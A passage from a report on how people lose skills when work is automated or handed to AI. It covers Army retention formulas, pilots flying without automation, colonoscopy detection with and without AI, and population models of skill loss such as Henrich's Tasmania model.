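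To set the points, the researchers began with 54 infantry and basic training tasks and compared each task's characteristics with the share of soldiers who could still do it when tested after two months. Their statistical model explained 79% of the differences between tasks. But none of the tasks required very complex thinking or had an excellent memory aid, so the researchers set the points for those answers arbitrarily.

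The formula has a serious weakness when applied to difficult mental work. The manual gives planning an attack as an example of very complex thinking. If the task has more than ten steps, some in a fixed order, gives little feedback and requires many technical facts, but has no time limit, it would score about 53. The formula's prediction reaches zero at a score of 80, so at 53 it would imply that no trained officer could plan an attack after even a short break.

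### How well the predictions held up

Rose and colleagues compared their predictions with the results of the artillery experiment:

| Retest | Average predicted pass rate | Average actual pass rate | Correlation across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 71% | 75% | 0.91 |
| Second | 53% | 60% | 0.61 |
| Third | 41% | 79% | 0.71 |

At the first retest, the method ranked the tasks very well and predicted the average pass rate closely. By the third, its prediction was 38 percentage points too low. The soldiers had done better after seven months than after two, probably because they had practised and some had already taken the earlier retests. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how fast soldiers forget over seven months without practice. The predictions were also calculated for four and six months, although by the report's own account five and seven months had passed. Using the correct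 intervals would have made the predictions even lower.

Some of the prediction errors for individual tasks were large. At the second retest, the method predicted that 37% of soldiers would choose the ammunition correctly, but only 9% did. At the third, it predicted that 4% would pass a test of an aiming instrument, but 70% did.

The artillery results influenced the final method, although the technical report describes the comparison as a true test on the grounds that the artillery tasks had played no part in developing the method. The researchers had tried several dozen formulas and chosen the one that best matched results over time, including the artillery soldiers' results. After the first version was too optimistic about timed artillery tasks, they also added the question about time limits and recalculated the points with those tasks included. The final version in the manual still needed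 a test on tasks not used to develop it.

By 2001, Stothard and Nicholson knew of only this one comparison between the method's predictions and actual performance. They liked how easy the questionnaire was to use but considered the method unreliable without more validation. They also objected that it ignores how well people first learned the task. In research they cite, people retained more if they kept practising after their first correct performance, provided they did at least half as many extra trials as they had needed to reach it.

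The Army's experiment only partly supports this objection. Half the soldiers on each task had to perform it correctly three times instead of once. They generally did better at the first retest, but the advantage had disappeared by the second. Two more correct performances may have been too little extra training to have a lasting effect, or later practice may have evened out the groups.

The soldiers tended to forget steps that neither the equipment nor the previous step prompted, such as subtracting a fixed correction when aligning a telescope. Stothard and Nicholson found that people often forget safety steps for the same reason. Australian army instructors told them of soldiers who "can shoot but they can't shoot safely". A former practitioner may therefore look competent in a quick demonstration and still leave out an important check.

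A good manual helps a great deal. In an earlier part of the Army project, vehicle mechanics who followed technical manuals averaged less than one error per task after two months without practice, though they worked more slowly. When speed is unimportant, keeping the manuals up to date may preserve more capacity than holding frequent refresher courses.

### Recent trainees and experienced practitioners

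Most of this research followed people who had just learned a task and tested them again within weeks or months. Planners who want to count retired practitioners need to know what happens to the skills of someone who did the work for 25 years and stopped ten years ago. Studies of airline pilots who seldom fly by hand come closer, but these pilots are still on the job.

An employer should be able to rely on a retired expert for longer than on a former trainee, but how much longer depends on which forgetting curve applies. Suppose a trainee drops below the pass mark a year after stopping, and an expert starts with twice as much skill. Under the exponential curve above, the expert falls to the trainee's starting level after 6.5 months and drops below the pass mark a year later, 18.5 months after stopping. Under the power law, the expert would stay above the mark for about eight years.

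Experts start from a higher level and may also forget more slowly. Stothard and Nicholson note that most studies follow one episode of learning, whereas an expert has learned, partly forgotten and relearned the skill many times. The few studies of relearning suggest that it changes how quickly people forget afterwards. They warn that the power law may not describe experts at all. They also cite a study in which people retained a significant amount of tank gunnery skill for up to 22 months after learning it on a simulator, so even recent trainees sometimes keep a skill for much longer than the averages suggest.

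Mental work is another gap in the evidence. The 2025 meta-analysis covers only skills with a motor component, while many of the tasks people hand over to AI consist of reading, judging and deciding. In Wang's data, skills decayed most in tasks with moderate mental demands and hardly any physical ones. Similarly, in the Army's infantry tests, no soldier could correctly name the military vehicles after two months, while performance on some physical tasks was still good. But naming vehicles mostly requires memorised facts, and an experienced doctor or grid controller also relies on understanding how the parts of a problem fit together. Neither the 6.5-month half-life nor the Army's 11 weeks shows how long that understanding lasts.

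## Skill loss in people still on the job: airline pilots and clinicians

An airline can have a full roster of licensed pilots who fly every week and still have too few who could manage without the automation. Its headcount, retirement forecast and vacancy rate would not show the shortage, because the pilots are still employed and logging hours while computers do much of the flying. Doctors who work with AI are in a similar position. In both professions, researchers have tested what people can still do with the automation switched off.

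### What 747 pilots could do without the computers

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports a five-hour experiment in a NASA simulator with 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours over their careers and 623 in the past year. But they had spent 73% of their career hours in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and guides it from one point on the route to the next.

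The researchers tested hand-flying by removing the automation in stages. The pilots first let the autopilot fly, then moved the controls themselves while following a flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. Finally they flew on "raw data", using only the basic instruments. Only two of the 16 pilots said they practised this way at least sometimes, yet most flew well. In 16 raw-data approaches to the runway, pilots drifted seriously once from the radio beam that marks the centreline and twice from the beam that marks the descent path. They noticed quickly and climbed away.

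The pilots did worse in the missed approach, the busy climb after a pilot abandons a landing. They missed 12 of 32 speed targets by more than 10 knots in one of the two hand-flown conditions, and 2 of 32 in the other. The paper's table lists the 12 misses under raw-data flying, but its text attributes them to flying with the flight director, so it is unclear which kind of practice the pilots lacked.

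The pilots had more serious trouble when they had to navigate by VOR beacons, which are ground-based radio transmitters, instead of the computer. All 16 had trained on the beacons, but none still practised navigating by them alone. All but one could tune a beacon, and all but one could fly to it, so they remembered how to work the equipment. But many lost track of where they were and what came next. Four pilots read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Seven misjudged where they had to abandon the approach, three went below the lowest altitude the chart allowed, and six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the approach. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of these errors.

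Casner and colleagues also simulated three instrument failures, after disabling the system that normally warns pilots of such faults:

| Failure | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Effect on the flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lags | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator is wrong | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
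| All airspeed readings are false | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

Fifteen of the 16 pilots worked out that the airspeed readings were false, but 15 also followed those readings until the stall warning went off, which meant the wings were close to losing lift. Half the pilots triggered the warning at least four times. Nearly all of them might have passed an oral exam on instrument faults. Pilots who had at least sometimes practised with puzzling readings in their airline's refresher courses did no better, perhaps because the courses repeat a few familiar faults.

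About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered from the flight more often made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30% of the differences in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow the computer's work and lose them if they don't. That is plausible, but a naturally inattentive pilot could daydream and navigate badly without having lost any skill.

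The experiment measured the pilots' current skill but not how much skill they had lost, because nobody had recorded how well they navigated when they were in practice. The copilot in the simulator worked for the researchers and had instructions not to point out mistakes. A real copilot would have caught some of them, though probably fewer if both pilots were out of practice.

### Why the pilot studies disagree about hand-flying

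Other researchers have found that hand-flying skills do decline. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul airline fleets fly an approach by hand on raw data. The long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path, and fleet predicted performance better than any other factor. Short-haul pilots made 16 or 17 landings a month, and long-haul pilots made two or three. Recent practice was a better predictor than total flying hours, hours on the aircraft type or time since flight school. However, the two fleets flew different Airbus models, so the aircraft may explain part of the gap.

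Ebbatson's doctoral thesis at Cranfield University, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009), also found that recent hand-flying mattered more than long-term experience. An examiner watched airline pilots fly a demanding task by hand and rated a significant proportion of them poor. Recent practice particularly helped them hold their airspeed. In *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. Their performance was below the standard for an airline transport pilot licence, the highest grade.

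Differences in scoring probably explain much of the disagreement with the 747 experiment. Casner and colleagues recorded an error only when a pilot was more than 300 feet off altitude or 10 knots off speed, or so far off course that the needle reached the end of its scale. Haslbeck and Hoermann averaged each pilot's deviation from the beam. If a long-haul pilot's needle moved twice as far from center as a short-haul pilot's but stayed on the scale, the long-haul pilot would have a worse average but no recorded course error.

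The 747 experiment was also too small to rule out a decline. Two descent-path errors in 16 approaches are compatible with a true error rate between about 2% and 38%. All 16 pilots also flew the same long-haul aircraft, so their recent practice may have varied too little for its effect to show.

The results are consistent if hand-flying becomes less precise without recent practice but usually stays within the limits of a routine flight. Gillen's pilots are the exception, since they did not meet a licence standard. A loss of precision can also cause damage. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 whose pilot chose to land by hand in good weather at East Midlands airport in England. The aircraft swung from side to side across its path and lost too much speed, and its tail struck the runway. Investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft and named the pilot's inadequate manual skill as a significant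 factor.

Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result assumes pilots once mastered hand-flying. If airlines train new pilots with less hand-flying, the result may no longer apply. Bainbridge described the same generational problem in process plants. A count of career hours would not show the change, because pilots log hours with the autopilot on the same way as hours of hand-flying.

### Recency rules as legal thresholds

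Aviation law limits how long a pilot may go without practice. Under US federal rules, airline pilots may serve on an aircraft type only if they have made at least three takeoffs and landings in it, or in an approved simulator, in the previous 90 days. A pilot who falls short must make three more under supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. The limits are looser outside the airlines. According to Casner and colleagues, a pilot who carries no passengers and navigates by sight can go almost two years without flying, while the limit for flying on instruments is six months.

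The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies a similar rule to people who run power reactors. To keep a licence active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts in the role every calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours on shift under supervision before returning to normal duty. Most shifts are uneventful and give little practice in handling a fault, so the commission also requires an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years.

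The aviation limits match the evidence only roughly. In a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots still handled the controls well if they had learned to do so thoroughly, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures and picturing the aircraft's position. Casner and colleagues see this research reflected in the shorter limit for instrument flying. That limit is rightly shorter than the two-year one, but six months is still longer than the four months after which the pilots' mental skills had declined.

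At two or three landings a month, long-haul pilots would make six to nine in 90 days, two to three times the legal minimum of three, yet they flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Meeting only the 90-day minimum is therefore unlikely to preserve a short-haul pilot's precision. It may still be enough for safety, because Haslbeck and Hoermann compared pilots with each other and not with a minimum safe standard.

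The rule also counts only takeoffs and landings, which a shorter interval would not change. A pilot can satisfy it indefinitely and never navigate without the computer. The 747 pilots were all in active service, so they presumably met the rule, yet 15 of the 16 made serious errors when they navigated without the computer.

Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, tries to calculate how often pilots need practice. He assumes skill decays exponentially and sets the minimum at 80% of the original level. For mental skills he uses a loss of about 30% in four months, a figure with no sound basis. At that rate a pilot would fall below the minimum after two and a half months, which would seem to support a limit of about 90 days between practice sessions. Leonidov attributes the 30% to Casner and colleagues, who tested each pilot only once and reported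 no rate of decline. He may have combined their figure for mind-wandering, also roughly 30%, with the four months of the 1971 experiment.

### Guidance without a required amount of practice

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has encouraged hand-flying for more than a decade. According to Leonidov, it called on airlines in 2013 to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand and to train them in switching between automated and manual flight. In 2017 it recommended that airlines allow and even encourage pilots to disconnect the autopilot as often as conditions safely allowed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued similar advice in 2013, and Airbus and Boeing have supported more manual flying practice.

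None of this advice sets a minimum amount of hand-flying. Leonidov found in December 2025 that the rules still did not require manual practice more often than at the annual proficiency check. At that check, examiners usually see a short stretch of hand-flying within a longer exercise and do not consistently grade it separately from the pilot's handling of the automation. A pass therefore shows that a pilot can manage the whole system, but it is weak evidence that the pilot can fly for long without the automation.

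Leonidov argues for more practice by citing 73 accidents between 2010 and 2024 in which airline crews lost control in flight. He classed weak manual skill as a contributing factor in 41 of them (56%). However, this category also includes crews who were slow to recognise what the aircraft was doing or who moved the controls wrongly. Even a well-practised pilot can make either mistake when surprised, so 56% probably overestimates the share of these accidents caused by lost skill.

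Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, a trade report on a survey of pilots, describes airlines that discourage hand-flying on normal flights or forbid it altogether. It also describes pilots who avoid hand-flying because they fear that flight-data monitoring will show them exceeding the permitted limits. The same data could show how many minutes each pilot has flown with the autopilot off, which would measure recent practice far better than a count of landings. But if an airline used the data to punish imprecise flying, its pilots would probably hand-fly less.

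### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Colonoscopy is a useful medical test case because hospitals can measure how well doctors perform it. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems analyse the video live and mark possible growths on the screen.

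*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 for a trial. The AI switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The researchers used past records to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, when the doctors were getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

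| Period | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the introduction of AI. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, but other things besides the AI also changed that winter.

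The trial randomised when doctors used the AI, but no centre continued without it for comparison. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, argued that tiredness or lack of time could have lowered the detection rate. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. The researchers could only partly adjust for this, because the records lacked the reason for the colonoscopy in 35% of cases before the AI was introduced and 40% afterwards.

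The detection rate with AI on supports these doubts because, at 25.3%, it was lower than the doctors had achieved unaided a few months earlier, although chance could explain that difference. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, the rates with and without AI would both fall, and the AI could still be helping. If the doctors had become less careful, the AI made up for only half of the loss. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

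The drop was also uneven. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The rate also fell furthest at the centres where it had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The doctors did not find fewer of the more dangerous growths. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy stayed at about 0.06, and the doctors found six cancers before the introduction of AI and eight after it, though these numbers are too small to be reassuring.

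Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead. The doctors had also kept practising without AI, since it was off in 47% of the later colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused without the AI, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had its help. A doctor who has started to wait for the marker on the screen might recover within days of losing the AI. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

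### Later results from Norway and Japan

The best follow-up so far comes from Norway. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that, unlike adenoma detection, does not require a laboratory result. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study.

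| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. The less experienced doctors' average appears to have improved, but mainly because the doctors with high detection rates did most of the colonoscopies in the last phase. Three of the seven doctors did only 56 of the group's 476 colonoscopies. In a model that accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy, the group's odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before AI. That comparison does not adjust for differences between patients, who were older in the last phase and so more likely to have polyps.

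The trial makes a large and lasting loss less likely, but it does not rule out a moderate one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The researchers planned for 688 colonoscopies per group in each phase to detect a change of that size, but the standard formula gives about 1,380. The last phase also lasted for months, so the average would hardly be affected by a poor first week or two after the AI's removal, the period that would matter most to a hospital that lost its AI in a cyberattack.

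Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up. If so, the effect goes away after doctors stop using AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) complicates this explanation. It followed doctors for three years at a Japanese centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. There were 53 of them, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). The study compared 2,356 colonoscopies done with AI to the same number done without it. As in Poland, the doctors used AI on some patients and not on others, but their unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. However, ordinary learning over the three years could have hidden a harmful effect of AI.

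The choice of measure matters here too. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that the Japanese doctors had found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggested that the AI might draw doctors' attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group reported 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and attributed the gap to small numbers and unmeasured differences between patients. The counts for high-grade adenomas, the most abnormal kind, were close, at 79 and 72. The percentages in the exchange make both gaps look wider, apparently because they are shares of growths found rather than of patients. The cancer gap remains unexplained, and a hospital that tracked only the adenoma detection rate would not have noticed it.

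*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the colonoscopy evidence inconsistent. Mori told Scientific American in June 2026 that the effect still needed confirmation and had no established remedy.

Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026) pooled randomised trials in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* and found that AI helped these doctors detect more adenomas. But in the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors lost most of their improvement when the AI was removed, so a trainee's good detection rate with AI may not show how well they would do without it. This is one more reason to hold final assessments without AI.

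### What to record beside the headcount

In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that hospitals audit performance with AI and without it separately. They argue that some loss of unaided skill may be harmless, since doctors who spend less effort spotting growths can spend more on steering the camera into blind spots or deciding what to remove. The loss becomes unsafe, they say, if nobody checks that doctors can still cope when the AI is missing or wrong. Without separate figures, a hospital could not tell whether its doctors had moved their effort to other parts of the job or simply got worse.

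The pilot studies suggest going further and recording each component of the skill separately. An invented record for a long-haul pilot might look like this:

| Component | Last done without automation | Last unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| Land by hand | 9 days ago | Pass |
| Abandon a landing and climb away by hand | 5 months ago, in a simulator | Pass |
| Navigate without the flight computer | 11 years ago | Fail |
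| Keep control with false airspeed readings | 8 months ago, in a simulator | Fail |

This pilot has a valid licence and satisfies the 90-day rule. The airline could count the pilot as a practitioner if only the autopilot failed, but not if the flight computer failed as well. The number of practitioners therefore depends on which equipment fails, and a headcount is meaningful only if it is given for a specific failure.

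The airline also needs to keep each pilot's results together, because separate pass rates do not show how many pilots can pass every test. Suppose that 90 of its 100 pilots pass the hand-flying test, 60 pass the navigation test and 55 pass the test with false airspeed readings. The number who pass all three could be as high as 55 if the same pilots tend to fail everything, or as low as five if different pilots fail different tests.

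Tests also have to be large enough to detect a decline. To be reasonably sure of noticing a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in one doctor's detection rate, a hospital would need about 820 colonoscopies before the change and 820 after it. A doctor working at roughly the pace of the Polish doctors would take two years or more to complete the second set, even with the AI off throughout. The hospital could test doctors more quickly by showing them all the same recorded colonoscopies, with known adenomas and no AI. This would measure how well they recognise a growth, but the hospital would have to separately assess how well they handle the camera.

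## Models of when the loss becomes irreversible

Unaided tests can show how many practitioners a function has today. Whether people can make up a shortage depends on how fast the remaining experts can train others and whether those experts will still be there when the training ends. Several models try to locate the point at which recovery goes from slow to impossible, and the simplest uses little more than multiplication.

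### Teacher-limited growth

Suppose 20 experts remain and the function needs 1,000. In five years each expert can train two people well enough to do the work and to teach it. If nobody leaves, the number triples every five years:

| Years from now | People who can do and teach the work |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 10 | 180 |
| 15 | 540 |
| 20 | 1,620 |

The group passes 1,000 only in the fourth cycle, when two thirds of the final 1,620 qualify. Money does little to speed up the start, because a government could build classrooms for 500 trainees in the first year but would have teachers for only 40.

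If all 20 experts retire three years from now, a class that starts today will still be two years short of competence when they leave. Unless the trainees can finish with manuals or foreign instructors, the number of practitioners will fall to zero and stay there. If the class had started two years ago, 40 new teachers would have qualified just as the experts left. Their number would have grown to 120, then 360, then 1,080, still passing 1,000 within 20 years of the start of the class. The two-year delay therefore prevents even a slow recovery, although the headcount today is 20 in both cases.

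Gradual departures slow the growth or reverse it. If a share s of the teachers stays for a whole cycle, and trainees fail to finish when their teacher leaves, each cycle multiplies the size of the group by 3s. If 10% of teachers leave each year, 59% stay for the full five-year cycle, so the group grows by 77% per cycle instead of tripling and takes 35 years to pass 1,000. If about 20% leave each year, only a third stay for a full cycle and the group stops growing.

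This formula contains no minimum teaching population, because 20 people grow at the same percentage rate as 2,000. A minimum appears when some practitioners are too busy to teach. If 15 people must do the daily work and only the others can teach, the number after each cycle is:

N(next) = s × (3N − 2 × 15)

With s at 59%, the group holds steady at about 23 people. A group of 30 grows to 35 and then to 45. A group of 20 shrinks to about 18 and then to 14, at which point nobody has time to teach. If an employer rearranged the work so that ten people could do it, the minimum would fall to about 15 and the group of 20 could grow. The minimum teaching population therefore depends on how many practitioners the trade can spare as well as on how hard the skill is.

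Very small groups can also lose all their teachers by chance. At the same exit rate, a lone teacher has a 41% chance of leaving before the first class finishes. The chance that all leave in that time is 17% with two teachers and practically zero with 20. The paper-mould maker Serge Pirard was in the lone teacher's position.

### When copies are worse than the original

The teacher-limited growth model assumes that every trainee becomes as good as the teacher. In the model the anthropologist Joseph Henrich presented in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), most learners instead end up worse than the person they copy, and a skill survives only if the group is large enough to produce a few who end up better.

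Each of N people has a skill score. The scores follow a Gumbel distribution, which resembles a bell curve with a longer tail of exceptionally good performers, and b measures how widely they spread. Everyone in the next generation copies the best person in the current one. The change in average skill then has two parts:

1. The best of N people scores, on average, b × ln N above the group's average, where ln is the natural logarithm. A larger group tends to have a better best member.
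2. The most common result of copying is a score a points below the best person's. Because a few learners do unusually well, the average result is slightly better, at a − 0.577b below.

Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the change in average skill per generation:

Change = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

Average skill falls when N is below exp(a/b − 0.577). The ratio a/b expresses how hard the skill is to copy, and each extra unit multiplies the threshold by about 2.7. The table gives the change per generation in multiples of b:

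| Number of learners | a/b = 5 | a/b = 7 | a/b = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −4.5 |
| 100 | +0.2 | −1.8 | −3.8 |
| 1,000 | +2.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 5,000 | +4.1 | +2.1 | +0.1 |
| Threshold | 83 people | 616 people | about 4,550 people |

If a population shrinks from 5,000 to 1,000, the hardest of these skills starts to decline while the other two continue to improve.

Henrich used this result to explain the history of Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools, while Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and barbed spears. At Rocky Cape, the ratio of stone to bone tools rose from 3 to 1 about 7,000 years ago to 15 to 1 about 4,000 years ago, and bone tools then disappeared. Meanwhile, stone tools gradually improved,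 which the model allows for simpler skills.

Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact. He assumed that men and women had different tasks and excluded children and older people, which left about 800 learners for each skill. With that many learners, any skill with a ratio a/b above about 7.3 would decline. Nobody had measured a or b for any Tasmanian tool, but Henrich hoped archaeologists would estimate them by experiment.

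In this model, a group that falls below the threshold can recover. The change in skill depends on the number of learners, not on how much skill the group has already lost, so skill recovers if the number rises back above the threshold. The decline can also be slow. With 300 learners and a ratio of 7, average skill falls by a little over half a standard deviation per generation. The formula also doesn't define a point at which a skill is gone because, as Mesoudi's tutorial *Model 9* points out, scores can rise or fall without limit and never reach a "zero skill". To predict when a skill will be lost, a planner would also need to specify the required standard and how far the group is currently above it.

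### Objections to Henrich's model, and the replies

The assumption that everyone copies the best person has drawn the most criticism. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) cites studies of small-scale societies in which people learn mostly from their parents. The link between population size and skill disappears if learners copy only their parents or copy what most people do, and it holds only for some population sizes if they copy at random.

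Henrich had already considered a mixture. If learners copy the best person a tenth of the time and their parents otherwise, the right-hand side of his equation shrinks to a tenth of its size. Skill then changes ten times more slowly, but the threshold stays the same. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) argue in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that this mixture matches the field studies. For example, young Aka men in central Africa learn most skills from their parents but learn to hunt elephants from renowned hunters. This answers the objection about the threshold, except for skills that people learn only within the family.

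The Gumbel distribution exaggerates the effect of population size if real skills follow an ordinary bell curve. Under the Gumbel, the best of 1,000 people is 5.4 standard deviations above average, compared with 3.2 under a bell curve. A fall from 1,000 people to 100 lowers the best score by 1.8 standard deviations under the Gumbel, but only 0.7 under a bell curve. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (Vaesen, 2012) found that Henrich's result mostly holds under a bell curve, but that explaining the same loss takes a larger drop in population. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) defined a complex skill as one whose parts depend on each other, and found a much weaker effect of population under that definition.

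Vaesen and colleagues raise two further points that matter more for modern professions. People can make up for a lack of gifted learners by practising longer. They can also specialise, which means fewer people learn each skill but each of them has more time for it. A country with 200 full-time surgeons would probably preserve surgery better than one with 2,000 people who each operated twice a year, although the formula gives a better result for the larger group.

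The Tasmanian evidence is also weaker than it appears. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up, and making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians kept weaving baskets and building bark canoes, which is harder. In their reply, Henrich and colleagues leave Tasmania to a separate paper and argue that little depends on a single case.

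Comparisons between societies have given mixed results. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. But Vaesen and colleagues accept eight studies as adequate tests because each also considered another cause, and six of those eight found no link with population size. *Expanding the causal menu* cites a later tally by Collard's group in which more than two thirds of tests failed to support the population-size hypothesis. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicted tool complexity better than population size did.

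Henrich and colleagues object that these tests counted the wrong people. The model's N is the number of people who share know-how, which may be far larger than a local census. One dataset treated nine Shoshone groups in western North America as separate populations, although Shoshone groups intermarried and held rituals together. Counting the wrong people is a serious flaw in the negative studies, but defining N by shared know-how also makes the hypothesis harder to test, since researchers can rarely measure who learned from whom.

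Laboratory experiments avoid that problem. Henrich and colleagues describe one in which groups saw how to make a simple tool that earned a low reward and a complex tool that earned a high one. Small groups were much more likely to lose the complex tool for good. Most such experiments support the model, though one found no effect of group size. Together, the experiments are good evidence that small groups can lose difficult skills through imperfect copying, but they do not show that the threshold for any real trade is 83 people or 616.

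The closest thing to a real measurement comes from Adrian Bell's study of women in Tonga learning a traditional weaving technique. Henrich and colleagues report that the weavers' skills followed a Gumbel distribution and that Bell's estimates of a and b made a loss of skill plausible if the instructors were not good enough. Tongans had lost this technique after European contact, and weavers began to reconstruct it from a tattered piece in a museum.

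### Professions with schools and manuals

Schooling could move the threshold in either direction. Manuals, recordings and good teaching make copying more accurate, which lowers a. If they reduced a/b from 7 to 5, the threshold would fall from 616 people to 83. But a standard course can also make learners more alike, which lowers b and leaves fewer people who outdo their teachers. If a fell from 7 to 5 while b fell from 1 to 0.6, a/b would rise to 8.3 and the threshold to about 2,300.

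Professions also have examinations, which the model lacks. A medical school fails students who fall below the standard or makes them repeat the year, which keeps the average doctor from getting steadily worse from one class to the next. If teaching deteriorated, the number of new doctors would drop before their skill did. This protection works only if the examiners can still recognise good unaided work.

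The formula also fits long apprenticeships poorly, because a master who corrects an apprentice for years removes many of the errors that it treats as permanent. With a single learner and a ratio of 5, it predicts that skill will fall by 3.4 standard deviations in one handover. Pirard learned mould making from a single master, yet papermakers kept ordering from him. They had few alternatives, so their orders do not prove that his work was as good as his master's, but they would probably have noticed a decline that large.

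The distinction between counting everyone and counting the people who share know-how also applies to professions. If 3,000 radiologists read scans with AI and 40 still read them unaided, a student who wants to learn unaided reading has 40 people to learn from. If those 40 are spread across ten hospitals and never see work from the other hospitals, the student may have only four.

### A threshold in the capability of AI

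Neither model so far includes a machine. Park and colleagues, who warn of "irreversible dependency", model what happens while an AI remains available. They follow two quantities that range from 0 to 1: human capability, H, and the share of tasks that people delegate, D. Two equations give the rate at which each one changes:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

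The first part of the capability equation is learning, at rate α. People learn only from the tasks they keep, 1 − D, and learn faster if they already have some skill. The small constant ε lets people who have lost all their skill start learning again. The second part is forgetting, at rate β, which grows with delegation. In the delegation equation, K is the AI's capability and D̄ is the average level of delegation. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate. The constants γ and δ set the strength of these two influences.

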